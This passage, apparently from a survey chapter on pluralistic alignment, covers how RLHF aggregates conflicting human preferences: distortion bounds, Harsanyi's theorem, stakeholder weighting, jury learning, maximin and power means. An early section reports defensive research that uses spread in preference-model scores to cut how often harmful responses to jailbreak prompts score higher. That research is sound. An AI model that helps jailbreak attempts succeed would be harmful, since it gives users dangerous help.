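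The researchers tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic. For half the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. The models weren't told which instruction applied. To measure hidden disagreement, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than the spread of scores within each response. A lower r² indicates more hidden disagreement. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 for the two combined, which shows that the method detected the conflict between the instructions.

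They then tried to use the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful help. Each preference model scored a safe and a harmful response to the same jailbreak prompt. The cautious versions ranked responses by the first percentile of the predicted scores, so a response did well only if nearly all its likely scores were good.

| Preference model trained on the combined data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
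|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious ranking. When the researchers ranked by the mean, both new versions did worse than the standard model. Training on harmlessness data alone reduced the failure rate to 3.7%, but the resulting model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

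These experiments tested preference models, not chatbots trained on them. The researchers created the disagreement by mixing two sets of instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about people who follow the same instructions but have different values. Rejecting responses with a wide spread of scores is sensible when the spread signals danger, but on a religious or political question it would push a system towards answers that nobody strongly objects to.

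### How strongly people care

The predicted spread still comes from comparisons, so it doesn't measure how much a response matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical assistant for American college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Their choices train the assistant to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

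Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units. If the 20% gain only two units each, mentioning it lowers average utility by 0.4 units. If everyone always picks the response they like better, the votes split 80 to 20 in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two populations, however they are counted.

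Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm given only comparisons can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct under certain conditions, for example if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same normal distribution for every response. Those conditions fail in the Pell Grant example because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content.

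Underweighting strong feelings isn't always a fault. The researchers point out that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences determine what a system does.

Collecting slightly more data from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

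### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can cost. They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{choose } x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. (It has nothing to do with the price of moving in the training objective, which happens to use the same letter.) The *distortion* of a method is

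$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

when there are many possible responses. With more comparisons per person, the same limit holds for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others, which includes the Borda count. One method, Nash learning, achieves this limit exactly. The worst case for the Borda count is at most the square of it, and at least about β when β is large.

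| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Optimal distortion | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Even in the worst case, the best method loses little of the achievable average utility when β = 1, but when β = 5 it can end up with only 39% of it.

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices carry information about how strong a preference is. Someone who slightly prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A hardly ever will. If people always chose what they preferred, both would choose A every time.

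The information is incomplete because the logistic curve flattens out. Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 responses. One of them, A, is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to everyone else. The other 99 are each worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% of people and nothing to the 20%. Members of the minority choose A over any other response 99.3% of the time. Members of the majority have such a mild preference that they choose the other response only 62% of the time. Overall, A wins 50% of its comparisons:

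$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 = 0.50$$

The other 99 responses also split evenly against one another. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the win rates don't distinguish A from the rest, so any method based on them can only pick at random. It will nearly always pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.5. The formula is the ratio between the curve's slope at zero, β/4, and its average slope over the full range of utility, σ(β) − ½.

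A developer can't easily look up β for its own annotators. A win rate of 73% could come from reliable choices and a small difference in utility, or from unreliable choices and a large difference. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much utility a particular system has lost.

### Training with a limit on drift

Standard training also limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that this limit can make the worst case much worse, because the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, which is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

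Their construction uses three responses. With β = 5, it can look like this:

| Response | Utility for 97.5% of people | Utility for 2.5% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

C is by far the best response, but the starting policy almost never produces it, and produces A and B about equally often. In the comparison data, however, C appears hundreds of times as often as A or B. Nearly everything the model learns about A and B therefore comes from comparisons with C, and B does very slightly better in those than A does. If people compared A and B directly, 71% would choose A, but the developer hardly ever asks them to make that comparison.

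The fitted scores put C first, B second and A third. The limit on drift lets the policy switch freely between A and B but produce C only rarely, so training moves almost all its output to B. People get an average utility of 0.025, when the same amount of drift could have given them 0.195, about 8 times as much. In a version of the same example with β = 10, the ratio is about 600. Nash learning keeps its optimal guarantee in this setting.

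This is a worst case that depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the starting policy produces. A developer can avoid it by collecting comparisons on the policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that setting, and nobody has proved a good guarantee for it.

They also prove that distortion can be arbitrarily large if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. This is relevant to Arena, which ranks AI systems with the same Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked systems more often. In principle, such a leaderboard could rank a much less useful system first, but the theorem isn't evidence that Arena's does.

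### Where the comparison with elections fails

Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a preference model has to deal with an unlimited number of possible responses, unlike an election, where every voter can rank a fixed list of candidates. Each annotator sees only a few responses, and different annotators see different ones. The model must also score responses that nobody has judged, and when such a score is wrong, the cause may be poor prediction rather than the voting rule.

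Dai and Fleisig argue that some standards for elections, such as a rule against ties or a rule that the majority's first choice must win, have no clear equivalent when the purpose is to score responses instead of choosing one winner. They also think strategic voting is less of a concern when there are very many alternatives. Other standards carry over with changes, such as unanimity, which has to cover responses and people missing from the training data.

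A Bradley–Terry fit gives equal weight to each comparison rather than each annotator. An annotator who judges 1,000 pairs therefore has ten times the influence of one who judges 100, unless the developer corrects for this or sets explicit stakeholder weights.

Unlike the winner of an election, who takes office, the highest-scoring response may never appear. People experience the policy, which depends on the starting model and the limit on how far training can move away from it, as well as on the scores. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good voting properties need not produce a policy that has them.

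Unlike an election, an AI system doesn't have to give everyone the same result if it can find out what distinguishes the people who disagree. The college assistant could ask applicants about their family's income and tell those who might qualify about the Pell Grant. This wouldn't help with a disagreement over whether the assistant should give anyone instructions for making a weapon, because the answer one person receives can affect everyone else.

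## Giving stakeholders explicit weights

When one response has to serve several people who disagree, a developer can state how much each of them counts instead of leaving it to the fitting procedure. The usual way is a weighted sum. If uᵢ(y) is the utility of response y for stakeholder i, and wᵢ is that stakeholder's weight, the score of the response is

$$R(y)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)$$

The weights are normally zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose Dina, Omar and Ruth ask an AI assistant to plan a weekend together. Plan A is a mountain hike, which Dina loves. Plan B is a city trip that all three would find fairly pleasant.

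| | Dina | Omar | Ruth | Score with equal weights | Score if Dina's weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.625 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.550 |

B wins with equal weights. If Omar and Ruth split the remaining weight equally, A wins once Dina's weight passes about 0.385. Whether she deserves that much depends on the arguments about equality, expertise and stakes. The result also depends on whether 0.4 units of Dina's utility are worth the same as 0.4 units of Omar's.

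### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Abram Bergson had recommended treating social welfare as a function of any form, chosen according to one's value judgements. Harsanyi derived the form from two requirements, which Mongin (1994) summarises. Every individual, and the planner who decides for all of them, must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that each values a gamble at its average utility. And whenever all the individuals are indifferent between two options, the planner must be indifferent too. The planner's utility is then

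$$u=\sum_i a_i u_i+b$$

The weekend trip shows why. If the assistant tosses a coin between A and B, the toss is worth 0.7 to Dina, 0.5 to Omar and 0.45 to Ruth. If a plan C gives them the same utilities for certain, all three are indifferent between C and the toss. The planner must then be indifferent too, and so must rate C exactly halfway between A and B. The same argument works for a biased coin and for any other plans, so the planner's score has to rise in a straight line with each person's utility. A planner who rated plans by their least happy traveller would give A 0.3 and B 0.5, but would give C 0.45 instead of the halfway score of 0.4.

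Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later researchers found other proofs. The assumptions are more open to dispute. Annotators' choices often break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that everyone must also use the same probabilities. If Dina wants to book the hike because she expects sunshine, and Ruth agrees because she expects rain to cancel it, their agreement gives the planner little reason to book it. The two requirements also allow negative weights, which would count someone's pleasure as a loss, so a further condition is needed to exclude them.

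Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* reaches equal weights by adding to Harsanyi's conditions, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives a unique set of weights from people's preferences over gambles alone. Anyone who dislikes the resulting weights can still reject the added conditions.

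There is also a dispute about what the numbers measure. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, if Dina's best possible weekend counts as 1 and her worst as 0, a utility of 0.9 for plan A means she is indifferent between plan A and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best weekend and a 10% chance of the worst. A very cautious person might give even a mediocre weekend 0.9 because she dislikes the gamble's risk. The weighted sum would then count her caution as enjoyment. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that John Broome calls this kind of doubt "the standard objection", which is that the theorem may not support utilitarianism unless the numbers are connected to well-being.

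Amartya Sen also criticised Harsanyi's theorems as having little to do with ethics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by assuming an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total utility. If that ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, his formula gives a weighted version of the same total. The reply assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's, so it only answers critics who accept this but doubt that gambles have any bearing on the total.

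AI researchers have used the theorem to argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even a developer who accepts this as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

### How a person's scale acts as a weight

Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Harsanyi disagreed. A developer who adds different people's utilities together is making such a comparison, whether or not it is justified.

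If we multiply both of Dina's utilities by two, A is worth 1.8 to her and B is worth 1.0. Her preferences don't change, including those between gambles, but with equal weights A now scores 0.833 and B scores 0.733. Doubling her utilities has the same effect on the ranking as doubling her weight relative to Omar's and Ruth's, which would give her 0.5 and them 0.25 each. Increasing her utilities by just over 25% is enough to move A ahead of B.

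When a developer fits a separate preference model to each person, the scale of that person's scores depends on how consistently they choose. Suppose the travellers choose as in the analysis of distortion, except that each has their own reliability β. A standard fit leaves out β, so each person's fitted score gaps are β times the true ones.

| | True gap, A minus B | Chooses A when β = 5 | Fitted gap | Chooses A when only Dina's β is 10 | Fitted gap |
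|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | +0.4 | 88% | +2.0 | 98% | +4.0 |
| Omar | −0.2 | 27% | −1.0 | 27% | −1.0 |
| Ruth | −0.3 | 18% | −1.5 | 18% | −1.5 |
| Total | −0.1 | | −0.5 | | +1.5 |

If all three are equally consistent, the fitted scores correctly favour B. If Dina is twice as consistent, they favour A, although she cares no more about hiking than before and the developer's settings still give all three equal weight. Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that the size of a person's fitted coefficients plays the role of β in this way.

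People who choose consistently sometimes care more, but they may also have taken more time or followed a crude rule, such as always choosing the shorter response. These cases can't be distinguished from comparisons alone. For someone whose choices the model can match perfectly, the best-fitting scale has no upper limit. Developers prevent this by penalising large coefficients, as Freedman does, but if the penalty is fixed, the scale also grows with the number of comparisons a person made.

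A developer could instead rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the same set of responses. With only two plans, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the weighted sum becomes a vote, which B wins by two to one. This removes the advantage of being decisive, but it gives people who barely care the same range as the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

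*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* proposes averaging how often people choose each option, which needs no common scale. In the example, the average for A is 44% when everyone is equally consistent and 48% when Dina is more decisive, so B stays ahead. Because a frequency can't exceed 100%, there is a limit to how much influence a person can gain by being decisive. *PEBS* (2026) keeps the ratings but estimates each rater's scale and offset. It pulls those estimates towards the group's so that a few odd ratings don't produce an extreme scale. This can improve predictions, but it can't show whether two people with the same corrected score benefit equally.

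### Predicting each juror's judgement

Calculating a weighted sum requires every stakeholder's utility for every response, and nobody can ask all of them each time. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) predict how each annotator would rate the toxicity of an online comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Their dataset has 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 annotators. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the annotators disagree with one another 36% of the time.

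The model combines a language model with a recommender system, the type of program that predicts which films a viewer will like. The language model converts a comment into a list of numbers. The recommender stores a similar list for each annotator and for each group the annotator belongs to, and learns how to combine these with the comment's list to predict the annotator's rating. The group lists help predict ratings by annotators who rated few comments, while the individual lists capture how a person differs from their groups.

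The developer then describes a jury, usually of 12 people. It might have six conservatives and six liberals, or include particular individuals. For each new comment, the system

1. randomly draws annotators who fit the description,
2. predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings,
3. repeats this for many other juries that fit the same description, and
4. returns the median jury's verdict, with the share of juries that reached the other verdict.

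Each of the twelve jury seats has a weight of one-twelfth. Jurors' ratings are not fully comparable even on a shared scale, because a juror who uses only 0 and 4 moves the average more than one who stays between 1 and 3. The system can take a majority vote instead of averaging the ratings.

Gordon and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings for individual annotators. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, had an error of 0.90 points. The error fell to 0.81 when the model used only the annotators' groups and to 0.61 with the full model, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62, nearly closing the gap.

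The researchers also tested 550 juries of ten people who had all rated the same comment. Jury learning predicted the jury's average rating with an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. It had an advantage because its input included the jurors' identities. The result shows that these identities matter in a group of ten, but not that the method would better predict a whole population's average opinion. The error of 0.27 is also larger than expected if the mistakes about different jurors were unrelated, since averaging ten such mistakes would reduce the individual error of 0.61 to about 0.2. Some mistakes probably affect the predictions for most jurors at once, and drawing more juries won't remove those.

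The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury each, and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the dataset's annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Weighting groups this way changed the classification of 14% of comments, but the study had no independent standard for deciding which classifications were better.

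Giving a small group many more seats also magnifies any mistakes about its members. Gordon and colleagues warn that recommender systems tend to treat similar people as interchangeable, which can erase unusual points of view, especially in small groups. Their software will not fill a jury if the dataset has too few people of the requested kind. It can also find the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. A developer can use this, like the 0.385 threshold for Dina's weight, to see how much the result depends on a disputed choice.

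### Personal models with shared parts

*LoRe* (2025) needs less data from each person because it assumes that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. It represents each person's utility as a mixture of K scoring functions that everyone shares:

$$u_i(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}\,v_k(y)$$

One function might reward bluntness and another detail, though learned functions often have no such simple meaning. The coefficient cᵢₖ is how much person i values what function k measures. The developer learns the shared functions once, from many people's comparisons, and then has to estimate only K coefficients for each new person. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to do this.

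Adding personal models together has a surprising consequence. The weighted sum is

$$R(y)=\sum_k\Big(\sum_i w_i c_{ik}\Big)v_k(y)$$

which is a single model with averaged coefficients. If half of the people have a coefficient of +1 for bluntness and the other half have −1, the average with equal weights is zero and the score ignores bluntness altogether. *PEBS* makes a similar criticism of ordinary pooled reward models, which fit an average rater who may not resemble any actual person. With personal models, the developer can at least see the disagreement and change the weights without collecting new labels. To make use of the disagreement, the developer has to keep the models separate, for example by letting them vote.

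Freedman's proposal does this, and also updates the jury as people's values change. A language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's personal model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Periodically, the developer asks new people a small selection of the original questions to estimate their coefficients. The shared functions stay fixed, so the update takes little work. Jurors retire after a set number of rounds. Because the jurors submit rankings, decisive jurors have no more influence than hesitant ones, but the vote also ignores how strongly each juror prefers one response to another.

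Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the current population's:

$$\text{distance}\le \text{estimation error}+\text{sampling error}+\frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Here ω is the number of rounds that each juror serves and δ is the most that the population's values can change between rounds. If jurors serve for five rounds, outdated values add at most 2δ. Shorter terms reduce this but make the jury smaller, so it is likely to represent the population less accurately.

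The only test so far used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman set by hand how much each century's people cared about six moral concerns, including care, authority and purity. The personal models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, while juries that mixed the centuries did so in one of three cases.

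These figures are weak evidence about real populations. Freedman used the same six concerns to create the simulated people and to model them, so the model could represent everything they cared about. Real people may start to care about something the fixed functions can't express. The proven limit doesn't cover that case, because it compares values only as far as those functions can represent them.

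### Weights that change with the wording

A developer who asks an LLM judge for one overall score leaves the weighting of stakeholders to the judge. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable that weighting is. The researchers built 60 plans of low, medium and high quality from five real requests for group trips, for groups of two, three, five and eight travellers. They then reworded each plan 55 ways without changing any facts. One set of rewordings changed only the order in which the text discussed the travellers. For one group of three, this moved the score from Gemini-3-Flash from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Gemini gave identical scores to identical texts, so the change can't have been random variation.

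To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers had Gemini give each traveller a satisfaction score ûᵢ and a weight wᵢ. They compared each weight with its average w̄ᵢ over the rewordings and calculated the resulting shift in the total:

$$\Delta R=\sum_i (w_i-\bar w_i)\,\hat u_i$$

In one plan for five people, Gemini gave two unhappy travellers 30% of the weight each, though their weights averaged 23% and 25% across all the rewordings. These larger weights, and the smaller ones for the other three travellers, lowered the score by 0.69 points.

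| Travellers | Average shift, as a share of the spread in scores | 95th percentile | Share of score variance due to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% | 5.3% |

The "spread" is the standard deviation of the scores for different wordings of the same plan. We therefore can't infer from a shift of 14% how often changing the weights would put a worse plan ahead of a better one, because that depends on how far apart the two plans' true scores are. The last column also shows that most of the instability came from changes in the satisfaction scores and only a small part from the weights.

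Zheng and colleagues derive a formula for the variance that unstable weights add. If every weight has the same error variance σ_η² and the errors always sum to zero, it is

$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\operatorname{Var}_i(u_i)$$

where n is the number of stakeholders and Varᵢ(uᵢ) measures how unequally the response satisfies them. If everyone is equally satisfied, moving weight between them makes no difference.

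The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.028 for plan A's score and 0.005 for plan B's when the weights for Dina, Omar and Ruth typically vary by 0.05. A's score varies more than five times as much because A pleases one person far more than the others. B's true lead is only 0.033, so if the errors are roughly normal and the judge scores the plans separately, A scores higher about 12% of the time.

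Despite the factor n²/(n − 1), larger groups don't always have noisier scores, because each person's weight is smaller in a larger group. If every weight varies by the same percentage, the variance of the score falls as n rises. The researchers found that weights varied by about 5% with two travellers and 11% with eight, but by the formula this increase is too small to offset the smaller weights. The larger shifts in bigger groups therefore probably came from greater differences in how satisfied the travellers were.

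Asking the judge many times and averaging the answers removes random variation, but the result still reflects the judge's average weights, which may not be the ones the developer wants.

### Setting the weights before scoring

The solution that Zheng and colleagues propose, DECOMPR, sets the weights from the travellers' requests before the system sees any plan. It then scores each traveller's satisfaction separately, using automatic checks where it can, and adds up the results. The idea behind the weights is that people who give up more by joining the group should count for more. Measuring that sacrifice would require planning a separate ideal trip for everyone, so DECOMPR uses a difficulty score dᵢ based on each traveller's strict requirements, softer preferences and conflicts with others:

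$$w_i=\frac{\exp(d_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(d_j/\tau)}$$

A higher τ makes the weights more equal. In the researchers' example, τ is 2 and three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 3 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 for these travellers scores 0.72 overall with equal weights but only 0.55 with these weights, because the traveller who is hardest to please is also the least satisfied.

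Fixed weights are consistent but not necessarily fair, and travellers can manipulate this rule by presenting wishes as strict requirements. Each strict requirement in the illustration adds 1 to a traveller's difficulty score. If the easiest traveller presented two more wishes as strict requirements, their weight would rise from 9% to 21%.

Fixing the weights had a modest effect on stability. The table shows the variance of Gemini's scores across rewordings of medium- and high-quality plans.

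| Method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, judge sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| The same satisfaction scores, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The same satisfaction scores, DECOMPR weights (τ = 5) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

With eight travellers, scoring each person separately reduced the variance from 1.57 to 0.96, and DECOMPR's weights reduced it further to 0.75. With two or five travellers, its weights were no more stable than the judge's. Equal weights did about as well throughout, so DECOMPR's weights are preferable only if they are fairer.

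The researchers also trained a language model with DECOMPR as the reward and tested it on 650 new tasks. It scored 7.07 for group utility and 49.8 for fairness. A model trained on one overall score got 6.50 and 46.4, and the model before this training got 6.17 and 48.1. DECOMPR's lead over the single-score method in fairness rose from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its lead in utility fell from 11.2% to 5.8%. The researchers' claim that DECOMPR's advantage grows as tasks get harder is therefore true only of fairness.

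The training results can't show how much the weights contributed, because DECOMPR also changed how the system measured satisfaction, and the researchers didn't train a model on the same measurements with equal weights. Four of the researchers also helped build the benchmark. All the experiments are about travel, where a program can check prices and timetables. In negotiation or collaborative writing, more of the score would have to come from an LLM's judgement.

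### Weighting annotators by reliability

Developers also give annotators unequal weights to reduce errors. If a question has one right answer and annotators make independent mistakes, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). On a question about a medicine, a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time would then outweigh the combined votes of five people who are each right 60% of the time.

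*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies reliability weights to the training of a policy. It estimates a reliability score for each annotator and calculates the weighted share of votes, P, for one of the two responses. It then measures how divided the annotators are by the entropy

$$H=-P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

This is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 when everyone agrees. Training gives more weight to comparisons with a clear result and less to "ambiguous or controversial comparisons". This is sensible when disagreement comes from mistakes, but when it comes from different values, the policy learns least from the questions on which stakeholders most need a fair compromise.

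Estimating reliability from agreement with the majority is riskier still. In the earlier example of a joke about an ethnic minority, most people did not call the joke harmful, but only two of the 12 minority members agreed with them. If the same pattern held for many jokes, a developer who used agreement as a measure of accuracy would estimate that minority members are right 17% of the time. Their weight would be log(0.17/0.83), or about −1.6, so a minority member's vote that a joke is harmful would count as evidence that it is harmless.

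Weighting people by their own consistency avoids this mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency in the PluriHarms data, so removing inconsistent annotators probably wouldn't have excluded any one group. It would still have changed the results, because the more consistent annotators rated harm higher.

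Consistency weights also put undecided people at a double disadvantage. Suppose Omar's preference is as strong as Dina's but he chooses half as consistently. A model fitted to his choices already gives him score gaps half the size of hers. If the developer then halves his weight because he seems unreliable, he has a quarter of her influence.

A developer can partly separate carelessness from indecision with "golden questions", which any attentive person would answer the same way. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of annotator behavior. In the first, the annotator sometimes answers at random, so someone who does this 20% of the time will get about 10% of even the easiest questions wrong. In the second, the annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with a personal level of reliability, so a hesitant person can do well on easy questions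 and still waver on close ones. If an annotator answers the golden questions correctly but keeps changing sides on whether the assistant should take a political stance, the developer has little reason to call that person unreliable. Reducing their weight would leave more of the decision to people who had already made up their minds.

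## Alternatives to a single weighted average

A weighted average lets gains for some people offset losses to others, whatever weights the developer chooses. A developer who objects to this can prioritize whoever does worst, choose at random whose preferences each response follows when people disagree, or give different people different responses.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*Maximin* scores each response by its utility for the stakeholder or group that likes it least, then picks the response with the highest score. In the weekend-trip example, it picks the city trip, whose lowest utility is 0.5 (Dina's), over the hike, whose lowest is 0.3 (Ruth's).

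Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the rule to language models. They first show what a single reward model does to a minority. Its predictions approach an average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the data. The distance between the pooled model and one fitted to a single group is at least proportional to

$$\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

where η is the group's share and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. A small group with unusual preferences therefore has the weakest guarantee. The paper calls a related theorem an "impossibility result", but it compares the policy with each group's own ideal. No single policy can match two different ideals, so maximin also falls short of them and only changes how the shortfall is shared.

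Their method needs comparisons that it can trace to individual annotators, but it doesn't need to know their groups in advance. It guesses which annotators belong together, fits a reward model to each group, uses those models to improve the guesses, and repeats. It then trains the policy π to maximise the lowest group score, with the usual price on moving away from the starting policy:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

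In one test on film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. A small language model trained on the pooled reward produced very positive text but did not keep it short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that maximin training did better. However, text can be both positive and short, so this test is weak evidence of how well maximin training works when groups' wishes conflict.

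Maximin training also depends on learning what the minority wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF fall significantly as its share of the data shrinks. This is probably because the minority's reward model has fewer comparisons to learn from, so the method works worst for the groups that most need protection.

If the group scores are accurate, maximin has the opposite problem. Suppose response X gives 99 people a utility of 0.9 and one person 0.3, while Y gives everyone 0.31. Maximin picks Y, which lowers the utility of 99 people by 0.59 each to raise one person's by 0.01. If a group dislikes every response, its score will always be the lowest, and nobody else's preferences will affect the choice.

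Maximin also depends on the scale of people's utilities, but halving Dina's utilities gives her more influence, whereas in a weighted sum doubling them does. If hers are halved, the city trip is worth only 0.25 to her, and the hike wins under maximin.

A less drastic rule maximises average utility while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method of this kind by Latham and Moharrami. With a minimum of 0.25, the method would choose X in the example above. The developer still has to decide which groups to protect and how high to set the minimum.

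### Between the average and the minimum

*Power means* connect the average to the minimum with a single number p:

$$M_p(y)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The weighted power mean with exponent p = 1 is the weighted average. As p falls, low utilities count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the weighted geometric mean, which with equal weights ranks responses by the product of everyone's utilities. As p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest utility matters.

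Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. The second response's score drops to 1.73 at p = 0 (the geometric mean), 1.5 at p = −1 and 1 at the minimum, while the first stays at 2. A moderate p favours even outcomes without letting one person decide the result. In the example with 99 people and one other person, the geometric mean is 0.89 for X and 0.31 for Y, and Y wins only if p is below about −140.

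The geometric mean also avoids having to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Doubling Dina's utilities multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the geometric mean does need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to her utilities can change the ranking.

All these rules take utilities as input, but comparisons provide poor information about utilities. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same even vote as one split into two strongly opposed camps. An egalitarian rule would treat these two populations very differently.

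Trying out different power means also takes a lot of computation, because changing p normally means training the policy again. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a way to break the problem into a series of weighted-sum problems, which take less computation to solve. It also describes how to build a small portfolio of policies that includes at least one close to the best for each of a wide range of rules. The people in charge can then compare the policies themselves instead of debating which p to use.

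### Lotteries for preferences that go in a circle

*Maximal lotteries* require only the share of people who prefer one response to another, whereas the rules so far require a measure of how much each person likes each response. A lottery here assigns each response a fixed probability of being produced.

In the earlier example, Ana, Bob and Carla's combined preferences among three colours form a cycle. Each cell in the table shows the share of them who prefer the row's colour minus the share who prefer the column's colour.

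| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| Blue | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Green | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Any colour chosen for certain loses to another by a third. A lottery that picks each colour a third of the time has an average margin of zero against all three, so no colour and no other lottery beats it. A lottery is maximal if it has this property:

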